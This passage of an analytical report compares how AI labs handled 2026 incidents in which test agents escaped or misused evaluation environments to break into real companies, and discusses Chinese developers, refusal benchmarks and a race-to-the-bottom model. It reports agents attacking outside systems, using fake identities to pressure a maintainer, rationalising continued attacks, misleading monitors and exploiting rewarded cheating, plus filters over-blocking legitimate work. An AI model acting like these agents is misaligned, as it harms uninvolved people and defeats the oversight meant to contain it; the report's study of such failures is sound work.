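METR's outside investigation did not check how OpenAI had dealt with the warnings. Its team spent six days on site, and OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network and the company's investigation process. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The account of the missed warnings therefore relies on what OpenAI itself reported. It is believable, because a company has little reason to invent such failures, but it may be incomplete.

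OpenAI was slower to report another incident. In June, its models accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told Australia on 10 September, between ten days and almost six weeks later. This case may be the better guide to how quickly OpenAI reports a problem that the victim has not already made public.

### Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three break-ins. It contacted the three organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The earliest break-in dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins.

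All three cases occurred in test environments run by Irregular, an outside contractor. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, which ran on 15 real systems, and then got into a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's systems and stopped when it worked out that they were real.

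In July Anthropic said its incidents were "quite different" from OpenAI's for four reasons. It had found them through a proactive review. Claude had gone through an open connection, whereas OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed environment. The test set-up was more at fault than the model, and the newest model had stopped by itself.

Only the point about the open connection has held up well. Anthropic did look before any victim complained, but it started two days after OpenAI's announcement. It withdrew the claim about the set-up in September, in a longer assessment of the incidents. That claim had relied on Claude's written reasoning, which kept referring to a simulation. For that assessment, Anthropic's researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original run, each time making it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it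 kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Claude had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. In similar re-runs, the research model mostly continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

The September assessment also described worse damage than the July account. It says that Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, and the July account had not mentioned any deletion. The September assessment also disclosed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. The first search had missed it, and staff found it only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

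That scan found all four known cases again, which is reassuring, but it relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the first stage. In a separate test, Anthropic found that its new monitors for reckless behaviour would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The scan could fail in the same way, since it relies on one Claude model to judge another.

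Greg Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained to Amodei on 2 September that Anthropic had refused to release its logs and had not said how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year. He doubted that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents, and he asked for a report as detailed as OpenAI's. He also asked whether Anthropic could now say that the three incidents were the only ones. That month's assessment showed that there had been others, and it included results of follow-up experiments that Casar had complained of not seeing.

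Anthropic has offered METR wider access than OpenAI did. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the incident period, and employees may share confidential information with the investigators. The value of this access depends on what METR can publish.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's response. It concedes that a security drive earlier in the year had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". A new filter blocks an agent's attempts to escape a test, and Anthropic paused some testing and training while it put such measures in place. It has asked testing partners to check that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, confirm that the task can be solved, tell the model what is off limits, and watch the runs as they happen. The models still need work. In a simulated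 version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in roughly 30%.

### Meta and Google

Meta's case resembles Anthropic's, but Meta said much less about it. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. This was another test run with Irregular, and again a configuration error had let the model reach the internet. Meta confirmed the breach on 5 August, according to the CNN report that the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*.

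Meta had learned of the breach from the contractor. A Meta spokesperson promised "a full retrospective once we have all the facts", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. The public learned of the breach because people familiar with it talked to a reporter, though Meta may have needed more time to investigate.

In a test in May, Google's AI entered the systems of three companies, the same number as in Anthropic's July disclosure. Google confirmed this in September, also after a press report. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged similar cases, and Anthropic had publicly urged other labs to review their records. Google therefore had less reason than the others to fear being singled out, but it still did not disclose the case before the press reported it.

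### xAI

The best-known incidents at xAI differed in that they involved a product already in public use. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network, and praised Hitler. xAI apologised within days. It said that a change to the software around the model, live for 16 hours, had led Grok to echo users' extremist posts, and that it had removed the faulty code.

In the weeks around New Year 2026, people used xAI's Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images, which spread on X. The company first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. It did not announce a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothes until mid-January. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the British media regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation.

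Disclosure times mean little here, since the public saw the harm as it happened. xAI's response is more informative. It restricted the feature to paying customers, who could still abuse it, and took the stronger measure only after governments had acted. The images probably harmed far more people than the break-ins described above, but they are weaker evidence about loss of control, because Grok was doing what its users asked. They mainly show that xAI released a feature without adequate safeguards and was slow to add them, which fits its low marks from the graders.

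### The UK's live-internet runs

The incidents so far come from different tests under different conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, accidentally produced something closer to a direct comparison. In July 2026 it ran a cyber exercise 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, across ten runs, that the models took against real people and organisations without permission.

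Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

The count of 17 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 to two by GPT-5.6 Sol exaggerates the difference, because AISI traces most of the 19 to a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and one of Sol's 35 (3%). A split this uneven would arise by chance about one time in fifty if the runs were independent, but they were not, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the public internet and later agents found and used them.

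The other five models took no such actions in the remaining 44 runs. That is weak evidence in their favour, because an even split would give each of them only about nine runs. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would still have about a one in eight chance of taking no such actions in nine runs. Some of the agents also had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible without going out of bounds.

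Still, the result is a problem for anyone who relies on the company gradings. Anthropic, which makes Mythos 5, came first in both the Future of Life Institute's index and SaferAI's scores, yet its model did worst here. The results don't contradict each other outright, because the gradings cover a company's policies and practices, while AISI observed models with some safeguards removed. But if Anthropic's better policies made its models themselves safer, Mythos 5 should have done better in this test.

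AISI also had a containment problem. It detected the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It published its account a week later. Like the companies, AISI had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran, so private ownership alone does not explain this failure.

### Why counting incidents misleads

Suppose a lab has *N* incidents, detects a fraction *d* of them, and publishes a fraction *p* of those it detects. The public count is then *N* × *d* × *p*. A lab with four incidents that finds and publishes all of them has a public count of four. A lab with 20 incidents that finds a quarter of them and publishes a fifth of those has a public count of one, even though it had five times as many incidents as the first lab.

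All four of Anthropic's known break-ins had happened by 22 July 2026, but its public count was still zero. The count rose to three because the company searched its files, and to four because it was gathering more files for METR.

In August Anthropic published a report on its own risks, which disclosed that its filters against help with biological weapons had not covered some of its contractors' conversations with Claude between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this gap the most serious thing in the document. The lapse was serious, but the story came from Anthropic's own report, and a lab with the same gap that published no such report would not have made headlines.

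During its work at OpenAI, METR worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in. It acknowledged that this worry had influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. So the penalty for openness may also lead outside investigators to soften their reports.

Adjusting for the amount of testing does not solve the problem. Anthropic's three July cases involved six runs out of 141,006, about one in 23,500. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents when about 700 joined the attack, which suggests a rate of roughly 1 to 3%. We can't conclude from these rates that OpenAI's models are hundreds of times more dangerous, because its agents recruited one another and many of them had impossible tasks in one unusually hard test, while Anthropic's total covers a much wider range of tests.

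Differences in capability also make the labs harder to compare, because a weaker model might try to break into a company and fail, leaving nothing for the victim to report. None of the break-ins described here involved a Grok model. Perhaps xAI contains its agents better, but it may also test them less, search its records less or disclose less of what it finds. Given how poorly xAI does on every other measure, its clean record here should not count for much.

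Six of the incidents, at three labs, can be traced to test environments run by one contractor, Irregular. ComplexDiscovery points out that Irregular ran the environments in the Anthropic and Meta cases and in a separate OpenAI case disclosed on 4 August. These incidents are therefore much weaker evidence about each lab's habits than six unrelated failures would be. But the labs are still responsible for relying on Irregular's set-up. Anthropic admits that it had largely trusted a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and had not checked it well enough.

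### Where the labs differ and where they don't

How quickly a lab discloses an incident depends on how long it takes to notice the incident and how long it then takes to tell anyone.

| Incident | When it happened | When the lab knew | When the lab told others |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | Victim 20 July, public 21 July |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June 2026 | August | Australia 10 September |
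| Anthropic, first three cases | From April 2026 | 24 July | Contacted victims 27 July, public 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January 2026 | August | Public in September |
| Google, three companies | May 2026 | Not known | Confirmed in September |

In most of these cases, the lab took longer to detect the incident than to disclose it. Anthropic took six days to publish its first three cases but about three months to detect the earliest of them, and it did not notice the fourth for around seven months. A lab cannot report an incident it hasn't detected, so a promise of prompt disclosure is worth little without monitoring.

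The labs differ more clearly in how fully they disclosed their incidents. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood's analysis ran to 91 pages, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic published its experiments and the transcript of its worst case, and retracted its favourable explanation. A correction that makes a company look worse is good evidence of honesty, though it also means the first account was too favourable. Meta and Google confirmed their cases only after the press had learned of them. On this evidence, OpenAI and Anthropic are ahead on disclosure, which is consistent with their higher marks for information sharing.

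At all four labs whose agents broke into outside systems, the agents kept pursuing their tasks at the expense of people who had nothing to do with them. Leaving a test environment is still a different fault from misbehaving within the permitted one. OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment, the models in Irregular's tests went through a connection that should have been shut, and AISI's agents had permission to use the internet but not to attack anyone. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

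OpenAI and Anthropic also suspect similar causes. OpenAI found that training had rewarded elaborate cheating, which became more common during a run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments that rewarded cheating, and the model then attacked outside systems in simulations. Its ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree. The company attributes this to its work this spring to find and repair such environments, which it suspects prevented worse incidents. If so, a lab's care in training does make a difference. But the AISI agents that tried to deceive a real maintainer were running on one of those ordinary models.

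## Are Chinese developers a different case?

The three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's index scored between 0.47 and 0.88, while the five American ones ranged from 0.65 to 2.66. On this evidence, Chinese developers look like a more uniform group than American ones. The gap may exist because Chinese developers are less careful, because Chinese law covers some of what Western companies handle through their own policies, or because the Chinese companies publish their models' weights, while the leading American labs mostly do not.

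### How alike are the companies?

The Chinese developers have little in common as businesses. Alibaba is an e-commerce giant with a cloud division, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Z.ai was founded in 2019 by researchers from Tsinghua University. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models for the US government, describes Z.ai's finances in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and by July was worth about $65 billion, roughly 600 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million. The charge that commercial pressure makes private labs unreliable clearly applies in China too.

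Their promises differ as well. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Z.ai and other AI companies pledged to write safety frameworks for severe risks. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign. Z.ai has not kept its pledge. It had no framework for SaferAI to score in 2025, and it still had none when the Future of Life Institute graded it in July 2026.

In other ways Z.ai is the most open of the three. It was the only one to answer the institute's 35-question survey, and the reviewers credited it with some capacity to respond to incidents. They praised Alibaba for disclosing how its models tend to misbehave and for properly handling an incident in which an agent acted without permission. They listed no comparable progress at DeepSeek.

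The index omits at least one major Chinese developer, Moonshot. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025.

### Can Chinese law replace company policy?

The main defence of Chinese developers' low grades is that the state already regulates them. An American lab has to publish its limits if it wants outsiders to know them, whereas a Chinese lab has to satisfy regulators before it can offer a public service and may see little point in writing a second set of rules for itself. The Future of Life Institute accepts part of this argument, noting that the shortage of voluntary commitments in China may partly reflect what regulators there expect.

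Chinese law requires developers to file their algorithms with the authorities and carry out a security assessment before launch. They must also label AI-generated content, record where their training data came from and make sure their models refuse certain requests. In 2026 the government added rules for services that imitate human companions. A national standard explains how to do the security assessment. It is officially voluntary, but companies follow it because regulators refer to it when they judge compliance. Regulators can fine companies up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover, suspend a service or revoke a licence.

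One clear advantage of a law over a company policy is that the company cannot rewrite it. Anthropic weakened its pause commitment in February 2026 by rewriting its own document, but Alibaba cannot change a filing requirement that way. This counts in China's favour for anyone who worries that nothing binds a lab to its current good behaviour.

But these laws mostly address other dangers. According to the institute's summary, no binding national rule or standard explicitly addresses the risks of frontier AI or sets out how companies should assess them. A developer could apparently comply with all the laws and never test whether its model helps with biological weapons or escapes human control. The government has signalled that it wants national standards for such risks. A draft from Shanghai gives companies some early guidance, but it is unclear whether the rest of the country will adopt it.

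Open weights weaken the legal defence further. China's 2023 measures on generative AI govern services offered to the public in China. Someone abroad who downloads a Chinese model and runs it privately is not using such a service, and any filters the developer added to satisfy its regulator stay on the developer's servers.

The institute's reviewers told all three Chinese companies that deferring entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. That seems a little harsh, because Toner and Tegmark object to companies deciding alone, and a company that waits for its regulator is at least not doing that. But waiting only helps if the regulator has set a limit for the danger in question. Regulators also depend on developers to find out what a new model can do, and a passive developer may not find out.

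A defender also cannot simply add credit for Chinese law to the grades, because the reviewers had already taken it into account. They wrote that each company's rating largely reflected the regulatory environment rather than its own safety leadership. The institute had given them a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each part of the index. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, is the founding dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing, so the panel included someone who knows the Chinese system.

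Chinese researchers have worked out what a fuller policy could contain. In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, published a risk management framework. It defines red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are concrete scenarios that could lead to them. Under the framework, a developer whose model crosses a red line should suspend development or deployment until the risk is under control. Several American labs have been weakening commitments of this kind.

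The laboratory has also tested models against the framework, and none crossed a red line in its 2025 assessment. In an update, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined cyber offence, manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. Several of these are directly relevant to loss of control, the danger that Chinese law leaves largely to the companies.

The framework does not bind DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, so it cannot make up for the policies they lack. But because it exists, they cannot use the excuse that nobody in China has worked out how to manage these risks. Chinese companies have also signed safety pledges within their own industry. The institute's reviewers gave companies without frameworks a little credit for signing commitments, but one reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

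### What did testers find?

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has had some of the closest outside scrutiny of any Chinese model. Z.ai released its weights in June 2026, and CAISI thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI judged it just a few months behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in cyber and biology. Yet it refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cyber or in dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons.

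In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyberattack requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It still refused most of them when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks that had no openly malicious framing and involved building a working exploit step by step.

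The two sets of results are therefore compatible. GLM-5.2 is much more likely to refuse a request because it states a bad purpose than because the work is dangerous, and an attacker can easily leave the purpose out. Such tasks are hard to police by refusal alone because a defender testing a company's own software might make the same request for a good reason.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than the other Chinese ones. None of 31 public prompt injection attacks succeeded against it. When CAISI's software tailored attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 seemed to resist longer than the other open models, but it failed sooner than the American closed ones. These differences are another reason not to judge all Chinese models by one of them.

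CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, so it has a reason to present Chinese models as both backward and unsafe. When NIST published CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, it said that President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study Chinese frontier models. CAISI's tasks include assessing "adversary AI systems", and NIST describes CAISI as important to American leadership in AI.

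But the GLM-5.2 assessment does not read like propaganda. It reports the model's strengths as well as its failures, and its worst finding, on exploit building, fits what SaferAI found separately. CAISI also reproduced some of Z.ai's published benchmark results to check that it had set the model up properly.

UK AISI provides a further check on capability. CAISI put GLM-5.2's cyber skills level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the closed frontier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a CAISI estimate of about eight months for DeepSeek V4, but that estimate covered all capabilities,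 not just cyber. Britain is an American ally, so its agreement doesn't remove every suspicion of bias. Still, neither body found the Chinese models so far behind that their safeguards hardly matter.

CAISI tested the American models' safeguards through cloud services, with the developers' filters switched on, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without ever testing Z.ai's service. Like Artificial Analysis's index, the test therefore measures what an attacker can get, not how carefully Z.ai protects its service. It also doesn't separate the effect of a developer's nationality from the effect of open weights.

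### Is the problem nationality or open weights?

*CyberDualEval* (2026) tested seven closed models and three open-weight ones, including a DeepSeek model, on a set of safe and risky cyber tasks. It attributes 5,586 of the closed models' 5,614 recorded refusals (99.5%) to the provider's content filters or to an automatic switch to another model. The other 28 were explicit refusals by the models themselves.

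The open models succeeded at about 60% of the risky tasks, while five of the seven closed models succeeded at none. The other two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, succeeded at 21.6% and 41.4%. But the closed models' filters also blocked legitimate work. The same five closed models refused every request for a proof of concept (a demonstration that a flaw can be exploited), including those the researchers had classed as safe. The open models completed more of the safe tasks.

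The pattern is similar in biology, where *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) reports that providers' filters accounted for more refusals than the models' own decisions in most of the set-ups tested. It also explains that when a filter blocks a request, the request never reaches the model, so nobody learns whether the model would have refused. Without their filters, the closed American models might therefore refuse much more often than 28 refusals out of 5,614 would suggest. Open weights probably explain a large part of the gap between American and Chinese models, but these tests can't establish how large.

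Some comparisons hold openness roughly constant. In Gray Swan's prompt injection test, attacks succeeded more often against an open model from Nvidia, an American company, than against Moonshot's Kimi, which counts against nationality as the explanation. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese open models, a difference that neither nationality nor openness can explain. The developers probably trained their models differently.

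Models from a single American lab can differ greatly too. *BioTIER* (2026) measured how often 52 models refused high-risk biology requests. DeepSeek-V3.1 came last, refusing 5.6% of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first, refusing 96.4%. But the older Claude Sonnet 4 refused only 28.1%, much closer to DeepSeek-V3.1 than to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers attribute the spread among Anthropic's models to its policy of concentrating its strongest protections in the most capable ones. That policy makes sense if weaker models can do less harm, and it is unrelated to the company's nationality.

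Publishing weights also limits what a cautious developer can do. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Only selected security partners could use it in the meantime. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It came third behind those two on a test of writing exploits.

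The delay counts in Z.ai's favour, since a company indifferent to misuse would have released the model at once. It also shows a Chinese developer restricting a dangerous model without a published framework. But Z.ai had helped to create the danger by training GLM-5.3 specifically to get better at finding vulnerabilities. The protection was also brief, because Z.ai has since published the weights, which it had admitted would end its control over the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

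Z.ai presents the release as a help to defenders, and this claim has some merit. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, it used GLM-5.2 because the guardrails on American frontier models stopped them from helping. Z.ai also claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Two weeks of restricted access gives defenders some time to repair such flaws before attackers get the same tool. The same head start would be much less useful for a model that could help with biological weapons, because nobody can fix people's vulnerability to such weapons in two weeks.

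Open weights explain much less about the missing safety frameworks. A company that publishes its weights can still say which dangers it tests for and when it would hold a model back. Meta and OpenAI both have frameworks and have released open models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of another model for risks from biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. The model's maker ran the tests under what it calls its Open Safety Framework and compared the model with a dozen open ones. Because the maker was judging its own model, its conclusion that the model's effect on all four risks is limited needs outside confirmation, but the tests were evidently feasible.

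Nationality does not explain the missing frameworks well either. Mistral is French and publishes open models, and the Future of Life Institute scored it below all three Chinese companies. The institute found that Mistral had no framework and said its leaders consistently played down the risks of frontier AI. One company is not enough to show how European developers behave in general, but Mistral has the same gaps without Chinese regulators to defer to. xAI, an American company, has a framework and still scored below Z.ai and Alibaba.

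A rule that trusted American labs and distrusted Chinese ones would therefore wrongly accept xAI and ignore the differences between Z.ai and DeepSeek. Judging each company separately is fairer to the Chinese developers, but it hardly weakens the verdict that they are unfit to hold catastrophic risk. Z.ai, the best graded of the three, has a D- overall and an F for existential safety, and it has not yet published the framework it promised in Seoul.

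## Why might competition pull careful labs toward the least careful?

Some labs are more careful than others, but caution takes time, and a careful lab may not stay careful while its rivals hurry. In a race to the bottom, companies cut safety because others have done so, until all of them are close to the least cautious. Anthropic cited this kind of pressure when it weakened its pause commitment in February 2026. It wrote that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes this passage and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who said that making promises alone did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

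Anthropic's founding rationale relies on the opposite process, the race to the top. Which process is more likely depends on how much companies gain by cutting corners and how much they lose by coming second.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

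A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's win. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins as long as the AI is safe. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company that expected to lose its whole market to the winner would have high enmity even if it did not hate its rivals.

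Now suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The leader chooses safety *s*. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It then wins, and its AI succeeds with that probability, so overtaking is worth almost *s* − *d*. Overtaking is therefore the better choice when

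*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

So the leader can maintain safety of at most *d*/*e*, or complete safety if *d*/*e* is 1 or more. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the limit is 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If the enmity is 0.5, the limit rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

In the second case, suppose the leader chose a safety level of 0.8. The follower would overtake, because winning with safety just under 0.5 would be worth nearly 0.5 to it, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the leader chose 0.6, both options would be worth 0.3 and the follower would have no reason to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reach such a point gradually, each trimming its precautions a little in response to the others.

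The leader remains more careful than the follower, which stays in contention at a safety level *d* below the leader's. The follower's level is 0 against the leader's 0.3 in the first case, and 0.3 against 0.6 in the second. An outside grader would still rightly rank the leader higher, but the leader would have a 70% chance of causing a disaster in the first case and a 40% chance in the second.

Anthropic's rules now also depend on whether it is ahead of its competitors. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) has an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors", and City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that the company will no longer pause development if it believes it isn't ahead.

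In the full model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Averaging over all possible leads gives the overall risk of disaster. With *µ* set to 1, the formulas in the paper give these results:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
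| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk here, mainly because the leader's closest rival is likely to be nearer. More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about each other or themselves. A leader that knows a rival is close behind also knows that it can't take many precautions without losing its lead.

The harmful information in the model is about capability, while outside graders mostly want to know about safety, so the model's result doesn't necessarily count against the openness they reward. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a company that is open about its intentions and actions can earn its rivals' trust and make them more willing to be careful in turn. In practice, though, it is hard to share safety information without sharing capability information,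 because a report on an AI system's dangers usually reveals how capable the system is.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes a single winner, a fixed trade-off between speed and safety, and no customers or laws that reward a careful team. AI companies fit these assumptions only in part, so the model's percentages are not forecasts.

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, point out that AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead and nobody finally wins. Coming second can even have advantages, because a later company can learn from the leader's research and knows more about the market and regulations it will face. If second place is worth having, a company loses less when a rival wins, which means lower enmity. Once enmity falls to 0.3, a lead of 0.3 is enough for complete safety.

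A perpetual race also gives companies time to build trust and to retaliate against a rival that cuts corners, which makes cooperation easier. But as long as being first brings some advantage and the companies are close together, each still gains by hurrying. Very fast progress would make the race more like a single contest again, with little time to build trust. If several companies release powerful systems, the safety of each matters, not just the winner's, so we would also need to know how their risks add up.

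The trade-off between speed and safety can also vary. When *µ* is large, skill matters more and a team gains relatively little by skimping on precautions. Raising *µ* from 1 to 3 cuts the risk from 67% to 30% for two teams that know each other's capability and have full enmity. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, one reader objected that an AI needs some safety to be of any use. Suppose that precautions up to a level of 0.5 do not slow a team down, because a less safe system would not work. The follower then gains nothing by going below 0.5, and a leader that is 0.3 ahead can raise its precautions to 0.8 without falling behind, even at full enmity.

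That is much better than 0.3, but it covers only the kind of safety that makes a product work. A company could release a model that doesn't refuse to help terrorists and still lose few sales.

The model also assumes that every team understands the danger equally well, a simplification that matters more for a report card of labs that differ in attitude. Askell and colleagues warn that companies may perceive the risks differently, and that a less cautious company then sees less downside to rushing ahead. Suppose the follower believes there is no danger. It would drop every precaution if that let it win, so at any enmity above zero, the leader's safety level could be no higher than its lead, *d*, without the follower overtaking it. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's limit would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, although nothing about the leader had changed.

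Anthropic's argument about pausing seems to depend on a careless rival. Suppose two teams both understand the danger, with a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, and the leader refuses to let its safety fall below 0.8. The follower wins with safety just under 0.5, because it does not want to take more risk than necessary. The leader loses, but the world is safer than if the leader had competed and settled for 0.3. The result is worse if the follower is careless for reasons of its own, or if a third team is close behind it. So whether a careful lab is right to keep racing depends partly on how reckless the next lab is.

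### When safety pays

Drug companies also benefit from being first, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and the market make unsafe products costly, which raises the "bottom" to a level of safety most people accept.

The LessWrong reader had suggested adding a government regulator to the model, which is easy to do. If the law requires every team to choose a precaution level of at least 0.5, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can choose 0.8 without falling behind, just as it could if the required precautions didn't slow teams down. This holds even against a follower that denies the danger, because the law stops it from going below 0.5. But the rule must bind every team, and someone must be able to measure whether each team complies.

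Askell and colleagues doubt that the incentives that work for drug safety are strong enough for AI. Customers can't easily tell how safe a complex model is, the company may not know either, and outsiders would bear much of the harm. A catastrophe could cost more than the company could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit deters the company less than it should. Regulators may understand the technology poorly, and a company can move to a country with looser rules.

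Anthropic is more hopeful about the market. Its *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among the company's values and describes a dynamic in which "AI developers must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems". It also says "the market agrees" about the responsibility to build such systems.

A simple game shows what would have to be true for competition to pull careful labs toward the least careful. The numbers below are invented, and each is one company's payoff given its own choice and its rival's.

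| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Company is careless | 4 | 1 |

Whatever its rival does, a company gets one point more by being careless than by being careful. So both companies are careless and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. This collective action problem is the usual picture of a race to the bottom.

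Suppose fines or lawsuits reduce the payoff of being careless beside a careful rival from 4 to 2. A company then does better by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. Caution can last, but only while the companies trust each other. If customers also reward a company for being the only careful one, raising that payoff from 0 to 2, then being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does. Anthropic's hope is closest to this last case, in which one company can be careful without waiting for the others and its rivals have good reason to follow.

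Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety: they trust each other, they gain a lot when all are careful, they suffer badly when none are, each loses little by being careful alone, and each gains little by being careless alone. Companies that are close together in the race find cooperation harder, because each could gain more by being careless alone.

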